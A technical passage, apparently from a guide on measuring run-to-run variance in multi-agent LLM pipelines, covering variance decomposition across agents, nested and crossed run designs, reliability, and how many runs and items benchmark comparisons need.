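Suppose a pipeline scores one proposal 12 times, and one of its agents sometimes orders a second search:

| Path | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 64, 65, 67, 68, 68, 69, 71, 72 | 68 |
| Two searches | 74, 77, 79, 82 | 78 |

A score distribution with two peaks suggests that the runs follow different paths, but a histogram of these 12 scores would show no clear gap. More runs do not always reveal two peaks, because two equally common groups with normal distributions and the same SD form separate peaks only if their means are more than two SDs apart.

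The engineer should therefore log the path of every run, including each branch taken, the value that triggered it, and the number of calls to each component. Runs that crash or time out belong in a separate group.

The law of total variance splits the variance in this log into a part within paths and a part between them. The squared deviations from each path's mean sum to 86, so the average variance within paths is 86/12, or 7.2. A third of the runs used two searches, and their mean is 10 points higher than the others', so the difference between paths adds (1/3) × (2/3) × 10², or 22.2. The total is 29.4, and 76% of it is associated with the path. The overall SD is 5.4 points, compared with 2.7 within a path. An engineer who saw only the overall SD might try to make the agents' scores steadier, even though most of the variance depends on whether the second search takes place.

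Small groups can differ by chance, so the engineer should compare the gap between their means with the standard error of that gap. Here the standard error is about 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 10.

The extra search may still not be the cause. If a high first estimate triggers the search, for example, the runs with two searches would have scored higher anyway. To test this, the engineer can save the pipeline's state just before the branch and run each path repeatedly from there. The difference between the two paths' mean scores is the effect of the branch. In a pipeline with many branches, testing one branch at a time is easier, since five yes-or-no branches allow 32 paths.

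Rare branches, like rare jumps in a single agent's number, are easy to miss. A branch that occurs in 5% of runs and moves the score by 20 points adds 19 to the variance (0.05 × 0.95 × 20²). That is more than the total variance of 18.33 in the proposal example, but a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of not including the branch.

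## Designing repeated runs and dividing the variance among agents

To find out how much of a score's variance each agent causes, an engineer can repeat the whole pipeline and then repeat only its later stages from saved outputs. Unlike the calculation from gains, this method doesn't assume that agents respond linearly to their inputs. It also captures noise that travels through the wording of a hand-off or a change of path.

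### The order of the runs

The design has five steps:

1. Fix the model versions, prompts, sampling settings, tools and data, and turn off response caching.
2. Run the whole pipeline several times on one item and save every hand-off. The variance of the final scores is the total run-to-run variance.
3. Take the first agent's output from one of those runs as a frozen input, and rerun everything after it several times. Do the same with the first agent's outputs from other runs, and average the variances.
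4. Freeze the next stage as well and rerun what remains. Continue until only the last agent runs.
5. Subtract each average variance from the one before it. The difference is the contribution of the stage that the engineer has just frozen.

The first step should hold constant only what stays constant in normal use. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists sources of variation besides the model's sampling, including ambiguous task instructions, tool errors, retries and timeouts. If a pipeline normally searches the live web, replaying saved search results in every run would hide a source of noise. The engineer can instead treat the search as a separate stage and freeze it later.

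Each run also needs a record of its conditions. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), a study of the accuracy that pipelines lose between their stages, stored the model, random seed, sampling settings and token limit with each result file. It also stored a checksum of the items, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The runs used four types of graphics processor, and the type can change outputs even at temperature 0. The files include the processor type only for runs made after the researchers added that field.

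Saving the hand-offs is simple if each agent reads only the previous agent's output. The three-agent pipeline in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) works this way, and its software saves the original text, both intermediate reports and the final label. If a later agent also reads earlier outputs, the engineer must freeze all of them from the same run, because mixing runs would remove the correlation between numbers that share upstream noise.

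Checkpoints for long-running agents need to save more information. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), language models run a shop in a simulated marketplace, and a run can continue in several ways from the same checkpoint. Logs and the agent's files were not enough to restore the agent's state exactly, so the checkpoints also contain the state of the marketplace and an exact copy of the shortened message history that the model reads.

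### Full and frozen reruns of the proposal example

With the invented figures for the proposal-scoring pipeline, very large numbers of runs would give these variances:

| Agents that run again | Frozen input | Variance of the final score | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | The proposal only | 18.33 | 4.28 |
| Reviewers and chair | The researcher's estimate | 9.33 | 3.05 |
| Chair | The reviewers' scores | 4.00 | 2.00 |

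Freezing the researcher's estimate lowers the variance by 9.00, which is 49% of the total. Freezing the reviewers' scores as well lowers it by another 5.33, or 29%. The remaining 4.00, or 22%, is the chair's own noise.

The subtraction is necessary because the researcher's noise reaches the score only through the later agents, which add noise of their own.

These shares match the ones calculated from the gains because the example follows the linear formula exactly. If freezing the researcher's output in a real pipeline lowered the variance by 15 instead of 9, the reviewers might be responding to the wording of the researcher's memo as well as its number.

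Freezing would have prevented the misleading shifts that *CausalOdyssey* reported after removing the agent that verifies the diagnosis. The correct disease moved into or out of first place for 57 patients, and the diagnosing agent's scores had also changed for all 57.

### Why one frozen output is not enough

A single frozen output can be unrepresentative. In the earlier example of the law of total variance, the reviewer's variance would be 9 with one upstream estimate frozen and 25 with the other, but the correct figure is their average, 17.

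This problem is worse when runs can take different paths. If one frozen estimate always triggers a second search and another never does, reruns from either one miss the variance between the two paths. That variance belongs to the upstream agent, because its output determines the path.

The frozen outputs should therefore be drawn at random from the full runs. Choosing the most typical ones would leave out the unusual estimates, which later agents may respond to differently.

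### The nested estimator

A nested design collects all these runs in one experiment. The engineer samples *a* estimates from the researcher, runs the three reviewers *b* times on each estimate, and calls the chair *n* times on each set of reviewers' scores. This produces *abn* final scores, from which the engineer calculates three variances:

- V₁ is the variance between the chair's scores for the same set of reviewers' scores, averaged over all sets.
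- V₂ is the variance between the mean scores of different sets for the same estimate, averaged over all estimates.
- V₃ is the variance between the mean scores of different estimates.

V₁ is the chair's contribution. V₂ contains the reviewers' contribution, but each mean covers only *n* calls to the chair, so V₂ also contains V₁/n. In the same way, V₃ contains V₂/b. The estimates are

chair = V₁,
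reviewers = V₂ − V₁/n,
researcher = V₃ − V₂/b.

With two sets per estimate and two chair calls per set, the expected values in the proposal example are V₁ = 4, V₂ = 7.33 and V₃ = 12.67. The reviewers' contribution is 7.33 − 4/2 = 5.33, and the researcher's is 12.67 − 7.33/2 = 9.00.

If failed runs leave the groups uneven, these formulas no longer apply exactly. Statistical software can then estimate the variance components by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that best fit all the scores together.

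The first agent's contribution is the hardest to estimate because the experiment contains few independent samples of its output. With ten estimates in the design above, the researcher's contribution of 9.00 has a standard error of about 6.2 if the noise is normal. Increasing the number of estimates to 50 lowers the standard error to about 2.7, while extra calls to the chair would barely reduce it.

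Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, applied a nested design to single models. They used 24 estimation tasks, with 12 versions of each task that differed in their facts, ten wordings of each version and 25 sampled answers to each prompt. They divided the variance among the facts, the wording and repeated sampling. Changes in the facts accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50% in the larger ones.

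They used analysis of variance because simply comparing the means would count the sampling noise left in each mean as an effect of wording.

### Negative estimates

A variance cannot be negative, but the difference between two estimated variances can be. Suppose an engineer runs the whole proposal pipeline three times and then reruns the reviewers and chair three times from one frozen estimate. The true variances are 18.33 and 9.33. With three normally distributed scores in each group, the probability that the noisier group shows the lower variance is

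9.33/(9.33 + 18.33) = 0.34.

In about a third of such experiments, the researcher's contribution would come out negative. With ten runs in each group, this would still happen about one time in six.

A negative estimate usually means that the contribution is too small to measure with that number of runs. For a single item, reporting the estimate as "not distinguishable from zero" is reasonable. An average over many items should include the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would leave the positive errors in place and make the average too high.

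Sometimes a negative estimate indicates that the statistical model doesn't fit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-model pipeline used in interpretability research. The first model reads texts that activate a feature (a pattern inside another neural network) and describes what the feature responds to. The second model tests the description, and the pipeline turns that model's answers into a score.

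The researchers drew five random sets of ten texts for each feature. The intraclass correlation across sets was negative in both networks for two of the four scoring methods. In the larger network, the two values were −0.049 and −0.078, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. Chance is unlikely to explain these two values, so the scores may not meet the model's assumption of independent noise.

Their study also shows that a variance component can include variation from sources other than the one it is named for. The component for the choice of texts made up 59% of the variance under one scoring method in the smaller network. But every new set of texts also led to a new description and new test answers, so this share includes any sampling noise from both models. To separate that noise from the effect of the texts, the researchers would need several descriptions of the same set of texts.

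### Interactions

An interaction occurs when the effect of one source of variation depends on another. For example, reviewers may disagree more when the researcher's estimate is very high. In the nested design, this extra disagreement counts as the reviewers' noise because it appears only when the reviewers run again. The shares still add up to 100%, but the reviewers' share would fall if the researcher stopped producing such high estimates.

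Prompts and models can also interact with the items, and extra runs don't reduce these effects. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this for models that rate language learners' responses. One prompt may lead to higher ratings for certain responses, and one model may rank responses differently from other models. These effects stay the same from run to run for a given prompt and model, so only averaging over more prompts or models reduces them.

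Results from *MM-ToolSandBox* suggest an interaction between judges and agents. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 both had success rates of 41.5%. The rates were 46.4% for GPT-5.4 and 50.4% for Kimi with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge, and 47.2% and 51.1% with Qwen 3.5. Both rates were higher with the second and third judges, but Kimi's rose by about four points more. Rerunning only the Claude judge would not reveal that difference.

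To estimate interactions, the engineer needs a crossed design, in which every prompt runs with every model and every item. Varying one factor at a time is not enough. Van der Ben and colleagues did not run all combinations, so they describe their variance estimates as approximate.

The engineer also has to decide which factors count as noise. If a pipeline will always use the same judge, the choice of judge adds no run-to-run variance, but it can bias the score. If the score is supposed to hold for any reasonable judge, differences between judges add to its uncertainty.

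### Projecting the variance of a planned design

Once a pilot has estimated the variance components, the engineer can calculate the variance of an average under other designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small crossed pilot for selecting judges and projects the variance by dividing each component by the number of samples the planned design averages over. In its applications, most of the variance usually came from one or two factors, most often the choice of judge, and further repeats mattered much less. These results are for averages over many items, so a single item's score may still be unstable.

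For the proposal pipeline, the variance of the average score is

9.00/a + 5.33/(ab) + 4.00/(abn).

The mean score of five complete runs (a = 5, b = n = 1) has a variance of 18.33/5 = 3.67, or a standard error of 1.9 points. If the reviewers and chair are instead rerun five times from one frozen estimate, the variance is 9.00 + 9.33/5 = 10.87, or a standard error of 3.3 points. An engineer who treated those five reruns as complete runs would calculate a standard error of only about 1.4 points.

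### How many runs an SD needs

An SD estimated from a few runs is very imprecise. If s is the SD estimated from n runs, σ is the true SD, and the scores are normally distributed, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs, this quantity lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of experiments. The 95% interval for the true SD is therefore s√(2/7.38) to s√(2/0.0506), or 0.52s to 6.3s.

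| Runs | 95% interval as a multiple of the estimated SD | Interval if the estimated SD is 4.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.2 to 26.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.6 to 12.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.9 to 7.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 3.3 to 6.3 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.2 | 3.6 to 5.3 |

The intervals are lopsided because the scores from a few runs can easily be close together by chance. Rare jumps and changes of path violate the assumption that scores are normally distributed, and a small set of runs that misses them can understate the SD even more.

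*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three complete runs of a data-processing system with each of three models. The SD of the overall pass rate ranged from 1.2 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.2 with GPT-4o, and the paper concludes that a single run is representative to within 4 points. But according to the table, with only three runs, the true SD with GPT-4o could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 20 points. The results on individual tasks are better evidence that Sonnet is steadier, because only seven tasks had outcomes that varied between runs with Sonnet, compared with 21 or 22 with the other models.

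Pooling the variance across several items gives a much more precise SD for the same number of runs per item. Three runs on each of 50 items give 50 × 2 = 100 degrees of freedom. The relative error of the pooled SD is then about 1/√200, or 7%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.88 to 1.16 times the estimate.

This precision depends on the items having similar variances. If ten of the 50 items caused all the noise, only those ten would contribute information, and the relative error would be about 16%. The pooled SD would also be too low for the ten noisy items and too high for the 40 stable ones.

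### Separating the judge from the agent

*MM-ToolSandBox* includes both of the measurements needed to separate a judge's noise from the rest of a system. In its test, an agent uses software tools to carry out requests from a simulated user, and a Claude 4.5 Sonnet judge decides whether it succeeded. The agent must meet five criteria, so a changed verdict on one of them can reverse the result. The SDs given earlier, from three complete reruns and three judge-only runs, allow a subtraction:

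| | SD of complete reruns | SD of the judge alone | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.13 |

The subtraction is valid only if both measurements used the same configuration. The complete reruns used GPT-5.4 with its "thinking-high" setting, whereas the judge test labels the model only "code-exec", the name of the interface. The first of GPT-5.4's three judge results is missing from the published table, but the other two and the mean imply that it was about 41.5%. The main results give the same success rate for thinking-high, compared with 36.1% for medium thinking and 29.1% for none, so the judge test probably used thinking-high too.

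The two measurements may not come from exactly the same set of tasks. The percentages in the judge test correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 265 tasks, but the published benchmark has 258. A difference of seven tasks should have little effect on the SDs.

For GPT-5.4, the judge would account for 0.95²/1.21², or about 62% of the variance. The remaining 38% includes variance from the simulated user as well as the agent, because a complete rerun restarts both. For Kimi, subtracting the judge's variance from the total gives a negative variance, which cannot be correct.

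Three runs are too few to divide the variance here. If the agent and simulated user together added as much variance as the judge, complete reruns would have twice the judge's variance. Even then, three complete reruns would show a lower SD than three reruns of the judge alone in a third of experiments. That chance would fall to 5% only if complete reruns had 19 times the judge's variance. Kimi's result is therefore compatible with a noisy agent, a perfectly steady one or anything between. GPT-5.4's split of 62% and 38% is no more reliable, although both shares are positive.

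The judge test also used only one set of saved records per model. If that set contained unusually many borderline cases, the test would overestimate the judge's average noise. A better design would run the judge several times on the records from each complete rerun.

### Reliability of an average over several runs

To tell systems apart, an engineer can compare the run-to-run noise with the differences between the systems. Pan and colleagues had each of 15 models run a shop ten times in the same simulated market, starting each run with $80,000. They scored each run by the shop's final net worth. The average score ranged from $20,856 for the weakest model to $188,488 for the strongest. Differences between runs of the same model made up 35.2% of the variation in the 150 scores.

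The other 64.8% slightly overstates the real differences between models, because each model's mean still contains a tenth of the noise. After subtracting that tenth, Pan and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.626, which is the reliability of a single run.

Averaging k runs leaves the variance between models, B, unchanged and divides the noise variance, W, by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

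R_k = B/(B + W/k).

For a single run, R₁ = B/(B + W), so W/B = (1 − R₁)/R₁. Substituting this into the first formula gives

R_k = kR₁/[1 + (k − 1)R₁],

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. With R₁ = 0.626, the reliability is 5 × 0.626/(1 + 4 × 0.626) = 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten.

Solving for k gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = [R/(1 − R)] × [(1 − R₁)/R₁].

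For a target of 0.8, the result is 2.4, so three runs per model would be enough. A target of 0.9 would take six.

Pan and colleagues also checked the result without this formula. They repeatedly split each model's ten runs into two random groups of five and ranked the models separately in each group. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, and the same three models led both in 98.7% of the splits.

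The reliability is high mainly because the 15 models differ so much, and a single model's average can still be imprecise. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, but its runs had an SD of $66,641, and one of them lost money. The 95% interval for its average is $140,816 to $236,160, which contains the averages of the next two models.

All the runs also used the same version of the market, with the same random seed for its events, so the market is like a single item. The ten runs measure how much each model's results vary in that market. Pan and colleagues note that other markets would require a separate test with several seeds.

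### Runs that fail

Some runs crash, run out of time or return nothing usable, and a single SD handles them badly. Suppose the proposal pipeline fails in 10% of runs and the software records a score of 0. The other runs average 72 with an SD of 4.28. The total variance is

0.9 × 18.33 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 72² = 483,

which gives an SD of 22 points. Failures cause about 97% of this variance, so dividing it among the agents would mostly show where the pipeline crashes. Leaving the failures out would give an SD of 4.28 and hide them completely.

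*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) analysed the two kinds of variation separately. In its tests, a coding agent had to find and use a specialist scientific model, for example to estimate distances to galaxies from images. The researchers combined different instructions, time limits and language models into 432 configurations and ran each one five times on each of four tasks.

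About 19% of the 8,640 runs ended without an answer because the agent ran out of time. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, some of the five runs finished and others didn't. This share ranged from 18% to 72% across tasks.

The researchers analysed the completed runs in two parts. They first checked whether each run was a genuine attempt, meaning that it beat a trivial score by a set margin. They then measured the variance of the scores among genuine attempts only. Without this split, a few very bad answers can dominate the noise estimate, because the calculation squares each deviation.

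In the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the language model alone, 20.6% of completed runs failed the first test. The share was 53.8% for the galaxy task but only 0.5% for a task about DNA sequences. The reliability of the scores also changed:

| Three tasks combined | All completed runs | Genuine attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from differences between configurations | 39.4% | 46.1% |
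| Variance between runs of one configuration | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| Runs needed for a reliability of 0.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

In whole runs, the values in the last row are seven and five. The second column includes only runs selected by their outcome. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that this selection can bias the variance estimate, so they report results with and without it. Excluding failures can also remove real differences between configurations. On an RNA-folding task, the share of variance from configurations fell from 45.7% to 35.2% when they kept only genuine attempts.

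A fourth task, with questions about astronomy, would need 54 runs to reach a reliability of 0.8 among genuine attempts. Almost every run used the same specialist model, so the configurations' scores hardly differed.

Five runs were also too few to give a precise average for some configurations. On the galaxy task, the 95% interval for a five-run average was typically plus or minus 92% of the gap between the trivial score and the specialist model's score. On the DNA and RNA tasks, it was typically plus or minus 13% of that gap.

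Estimating failure rates also takes more runs than this. A configuration that finishes all five of its runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 45%, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. After 30 successful runs, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10%.

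## Benchmark averages and comparisons between two systems

Most published scores are averages over many items. Averaging reduces run-to-run noise, but the choice of items adds its own uncertainty.

Suppose the proposal pipeline scores each of 100 proposals once, and run noise gives each score an SD of 4.28 points. If the runs on different proposals are independent, the average has a standard error of 4.28/√100, or 0.43 points. If the proposals are also a random sample of all those the pipeline might receive, and their expected scores differ with an SD of 12, the standard error is √[(12² + 18.33)/100], or 1.27 points, where 18.33 is the run-noise variance.

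The 0.43 applies only to these 100 proposals, so it is enough for a funder scoring this year's applicants. A developer making a general claim about the pipeline needs the 1.27.

| Runs per proposal | Standard error, same 100 proposals | Standard error, new proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.20 |

Running each proposal five times and averaging the scores more than halves the standard error from run-to-run noise, but it barely changes the standard error that also includes variation between proposals. Halving that second error takes four times as many proposals.

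An engineer with five runs can estimate the 0.43 by calculating the SD of the five run averages, but this estimate has a typical relative error of about 35%. Pooling the run-to-run SD across proposals and dividing by √100 reduces the error to about 3.5% if the noise is normal and similar across proposals. In a simulation with 100 pass-or-fail items and five runs, Wang found that the variance estimated from run averages was about 500 times more variable than the variance estimated from items.

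The second method relies on independence between items. Suppose one agent writes a new scoring rubric at the start of each run, and the rubric shifts all 100 scores together with an SD of 2 points. The average then has a standard error of √(2² + 0.43²), or about 2.05 points, and adding proposals hardly reduces it. The item-level calculation would give 0.47. When the run averages vary much more than the item-level calculation implies, the engineer should look for an output that all the items share.

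Averages over a few items can remain very noisy. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models manage a simulated supply chain, and one measure is how strongly each company's orders amplify swings in customer demand. *MANGO Arena* tested a model called Luna in two rounds with the same prompts, settings and three random seeds. In a scenario with a fire, the factory's figure for one seed was 6.9 in the first round and 113.4 in the second, with no failed calls in either. In the first round, the factory's amplification was similar without the fire (63.6) and with it (59.5), although some of that round's games without a fire included failed calls. In the second, the fire seemed to increase amplification about sixfold, from 17.1 to 99.4.

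### Comparing two systems on the same items

A weak proposal tends to score low with any competent system, so if two systems score the same proposals, subtracting their scores proposal by proposal removes most of the score variation caused by differences between proposals. Jarmak (2026) recommends this item-by-item comparison in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

Suppose a second pipeline has the same item SD and run noise as the first, and the two pipelines' expected scores have a correlation of 0.95 across proposals. With N shared items and R runs of each system per item, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

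[2 × item variance × (1 − 0.95) + 2 × run variance/R]/N.

If each system scores its own separate sample of 100 proposals, the factor (1 − 0.95) disappears.

| Comparison over 100 proposals | Item part, per proposal | Run part, per proposal | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different proposals, one run | 288.0 | 36.7 | 1.80 |
| Same proposals, one run | 14.4 | 36.7 | 0.71 |
| Same proposals, five runs | 14.4 | 7.3 | 0.47 |
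| Same proposals, unlimited runs | 14.4 | 0 | 0.38 |

A lead of 1.5 points would be 0.8 standard errors if the two systems used different proposals and 2.1 if they used the same ones. With five runs of each system, it would be 3.2 standard errors.

The engineer can calculate these standard errors without knowing the correlation, by averaging each system's runs on each item, subtracting one system's average from the other's, and dividing the SD of these differences by √N. That SD includes both kinds of noise, even with one run per item. The 0.95 is the correlation between the two systems' expected scores, so the correlation between their single-run scores would be lower, at about 0.84.

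Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, used this design to compare a five-agent system that answers questions about Korean policy reports with a simple one that searches once and writes an answer. They ran both systems three times on the same 100 questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the five-agent system led by 0.060 points in correctness, with a 95% interval from −0.080 to 0.200. Under a different grading procedure it trailed by 0.010 points, so the data do not establish which system is more often correct. Its answers were more complete by 0.226 points on the 90 answerable questions, with an interval from 0.115 to 0.344. Single results were much less stable than these averages. On one question, the five-agent system got full marks for correctness in the first run and none in the third.

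### Why two studies reach different conclusions about repeated runs

Wang reports that run noise usually exceeds item noise when two models answer the same questions, so averaging repeated runs can make comparisons much more sensitive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, find that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval of a typical model's score by only 14%. The two results are compatible because Wang's concerns the difference between two models' scores, while the 14% applies to a single model's score.

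Wang analysed question-level results for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, concentrating on pairs with similar overall scores. The MATH500 data included about 1,000 answers per question from each model. In a typical comparison on that benchmark, the standard error from item noise was less than half that from run noise.

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran each model five times per problem with each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. They used LeetCode's hidden tests to determine whether each of the 15,840 programs passed. The researchers then estimated how precisely one model's average predicts its success rate on new problems of the same kind.

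For one model, the variance with a single run per problem is larger than the variance with unlimited runs by a factor of

1 + run variance/item variance.

The median factor was 1.34 across the 14 models with consistent settings. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so at this median it can shrink by at most 14% (1 − 1/√1.34). For individual models, the maximum reduction ranged from 2% to 23%.

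Pairing changes this ratio. A comparison contains the run noise of both models, but only the part of the item variance that they do not share. If the models have similar variances and their expected scores have a correlation of ρ, the ratio becomes

run variance/[item variance × (1 − ρ)].

With Zhou and colleagues' median ratio of 0.34, run noise exceeds item noise when the correlation ρ is above 0.66. At ρ = 0.95, run noise has 6.8 times the variance of item noise, and unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the difference by 64%. In the proposal example, unlimited runs would narrow one pipeline's interval by 6% and the interval for the paired difference by 47%.

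Zhou and colleagues' comparisons fit this explanation fairly well. After five runs, Gemini 3 Flash led QwQ-Plus by 8.3 points, and the researchers estimated a 98.9% probability that it is better on such problems. If the errors are roughly normal, this implies a standard error of 3.6 points. Subtracting the run noise leaves about 3.0 points of item noise. With only one run per problem, the run noise would be about 3.5 points. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gives 2.9 points of item noise and 3.1 of run noise. For Haiku and Qwen-Turbo, item noise is larger than run noise, at 3.0 points against 2.0, because Qwen-Turbo's results hardly changed between runs.

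Temperature also affects the balance between item noise and run noise. On CRUXEval, a benchmark on predicting what programs do, Wang found that most of the noise was item noise at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Across benchmarks, run noise was usually larger at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. Zhou and colleagues used a relatively low temperature of 0.3, and they warn that their 14% figure may not hold at higher temperatures.

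The tasks also differ in how much their results vary between runs. A model typically passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the LeetCode problems, so there was little variation for repeated runs to average out. Longer tasks can be less predictable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that one coding agent, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym software, solved 52.9% of software repair tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. Its outcome changed between attempts on 37% of the tasks.

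Repeated runs help most when the two systems are very similar, because their expected scores are then highly correlated. In Wang's example, which compares two versions of a model that started training from the same point, the standard error from item noise was about one sixth of that from run noise. Averaging 36 answers per task would therefore cut the total standard error to about a quarter. Two versions of a multi-agent pipeline that differ in only one agent may be similarly close.

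### How many runs per item

Suppose adding an item to a benchmark costs c_item, for example to write the question and check the reference answer, and each run costs c_run. A budget B pays for N = B/(c_item + R × c_run) items with R runs each. The variance of the average over new items is then

(item variance + run variance/R) × (c_item + R × c_run)/B.

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on R. One is item variance × c_run × R, which grows with R, and the other is run variance × c_item/R, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

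R = √[(run variance/item variance) × (c_item/c_run)].

In the proposal example, suppose a new proposal costs as much as 20 runs. For one pipeline's average, the formula gives √(18.33/144 × 20), or 1.6, so two runs per proposal are best, though one is almost as good. For a comparison of two pipelines, the formula uses the variances of the difference. Each run now involves both pipelines and costs twice as much, so a new proposal costs as much as 10 runs, and the formula gives √(36.7/14.4 × 10), or about five. With the same total budget, the standard error of the difference would be 31% higher with one run per proposal than with five, but only 5% higher with ten.

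Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula. For a single model on their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best when it takes as much as about 88 runs. Using somewhat too many runs does little harm. If a new problem took only as much as about 8.8 runs, using five runs per problem would make the interval 9% wider than using the best number.

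If adding an item takes no resources beyond the calls themselves, one run per item is best under the formula. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* illustrates this on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of a model's score. Using the budget for three repeats of each call produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as dividing it among questions, prompts and repeats according to their measured variances. Questions can be added only until the whole benchmark is in use.

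For a fixed set of items, only run noise matters, and extra runs are most useful on the items whose scores vary most. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that stops testing an item when its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, the software cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs across nine test settings without changing the overall conclusions.

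Some repetition is useful even when it does not make the average more precise. With one run per item, an evaluator cannot tell whether a failure reflects a hard item or an unlucky run. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 a second time. If a task's two results rarely disagree, the skipped runs would probably have made little difference, so the confidence interval for the full set of 4,400 runs can be narrower.

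They tested this design on recorded results from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Compared with choosing 1,100 of the planned runs completely at random, it gave narrower intervals on average in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 31%.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem for a similar reason, but such a pilot gives only a rough estimate. When they used two or three runs on half their problems to predict the factor (1 + run variance/item variance) on the other half, the typical error was 0.18 to 0.27, more than half of the 0.34 by which the median factor exceeds 1.

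### Why pooling all the runs gives wrong intervals

In the example, with five runs on each of 100 proposals, the standard error of the average is 1.22 points for new proposals and 0.19 for the same 100. Treating the 500 scores as independent and dividing their SD by √500 gives √(162.33/500), or 0.57 points, which is wrong in both cases.

For new proposals, 0.57 is too small because scoring one proposal five times is not the same as scoring five different proposals. A weak proposal in the sample lowers the average in all five runs. For the fixed set, 0.57 is too large because it includes the stable differences between proposals as noise, although those differences would be the same in another set of runs.

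Zhou and colleagues measured both errors. With five runs on 99 problems, the pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the fixed set by a factor of 1.96. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, when it should have been 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, the nominal 95% pooled interval contained the true average over new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

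The first factor depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC) between runs on the same item. For new items, pooling R runs per item makes the interval too narrow by a factor of about √[1 + (R − 1) × ICC]. With five runs per item and the median ICC of 0.744, the formula gives √(1 + 4 × 0.744), or 1.99, close to the measured 2.05.

Many rankings turn out to be uncertain when confidence intervals are calculated correctly. Even using paired comparisons with five runs, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking at the 95% level, including every such pair among the top three models.

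### Single-run scores on a coding benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* shows how much the average can vary even on a large, fixed set of tasks. The researchers combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 complete attempts.

The range of the ten success rates (highest minus lowest) was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the SD was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. A range tends to grow with the number of runs. For ten normally distributed results it averages about 3.1 SDs, so the ranges and SDs are consistent. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the SD in any of the six pairings of model and program.

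These SDs are about what one would expect for a benchmark of this size. Wang's model of how success probabilities differ between questions predicts a run variance of roughly p(1 − p)/2 per task, where p is the overall success rate. For 500 tasks and the success rates in this study, that gives SDs of 1.2 to 1.5 points. An SD estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so chance could explain much of the difference between the predicted and measured values.

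To find the number of runs needed to detect an improvement of Δ points, the researchers use

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD²/Δ².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With the reported median SD of 1.5 points, each system needs nine runs to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point. A gain of 2 or 3 points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

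The formula includes only run noise, so its result applies only to these 500 tasks. If a new system's advantage varies across tasks with an SD of 25 percentage points, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of 25/√500, or about 1.1 points. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce this error, so no number of reruns could reliably establish a 1-point gain on new tasks.

### An ablation that measured only noise

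An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. In a multi-agent pipeline, the full and ablated versions usually run separately, so an unchanged upstream agent can produce different outputs in each.

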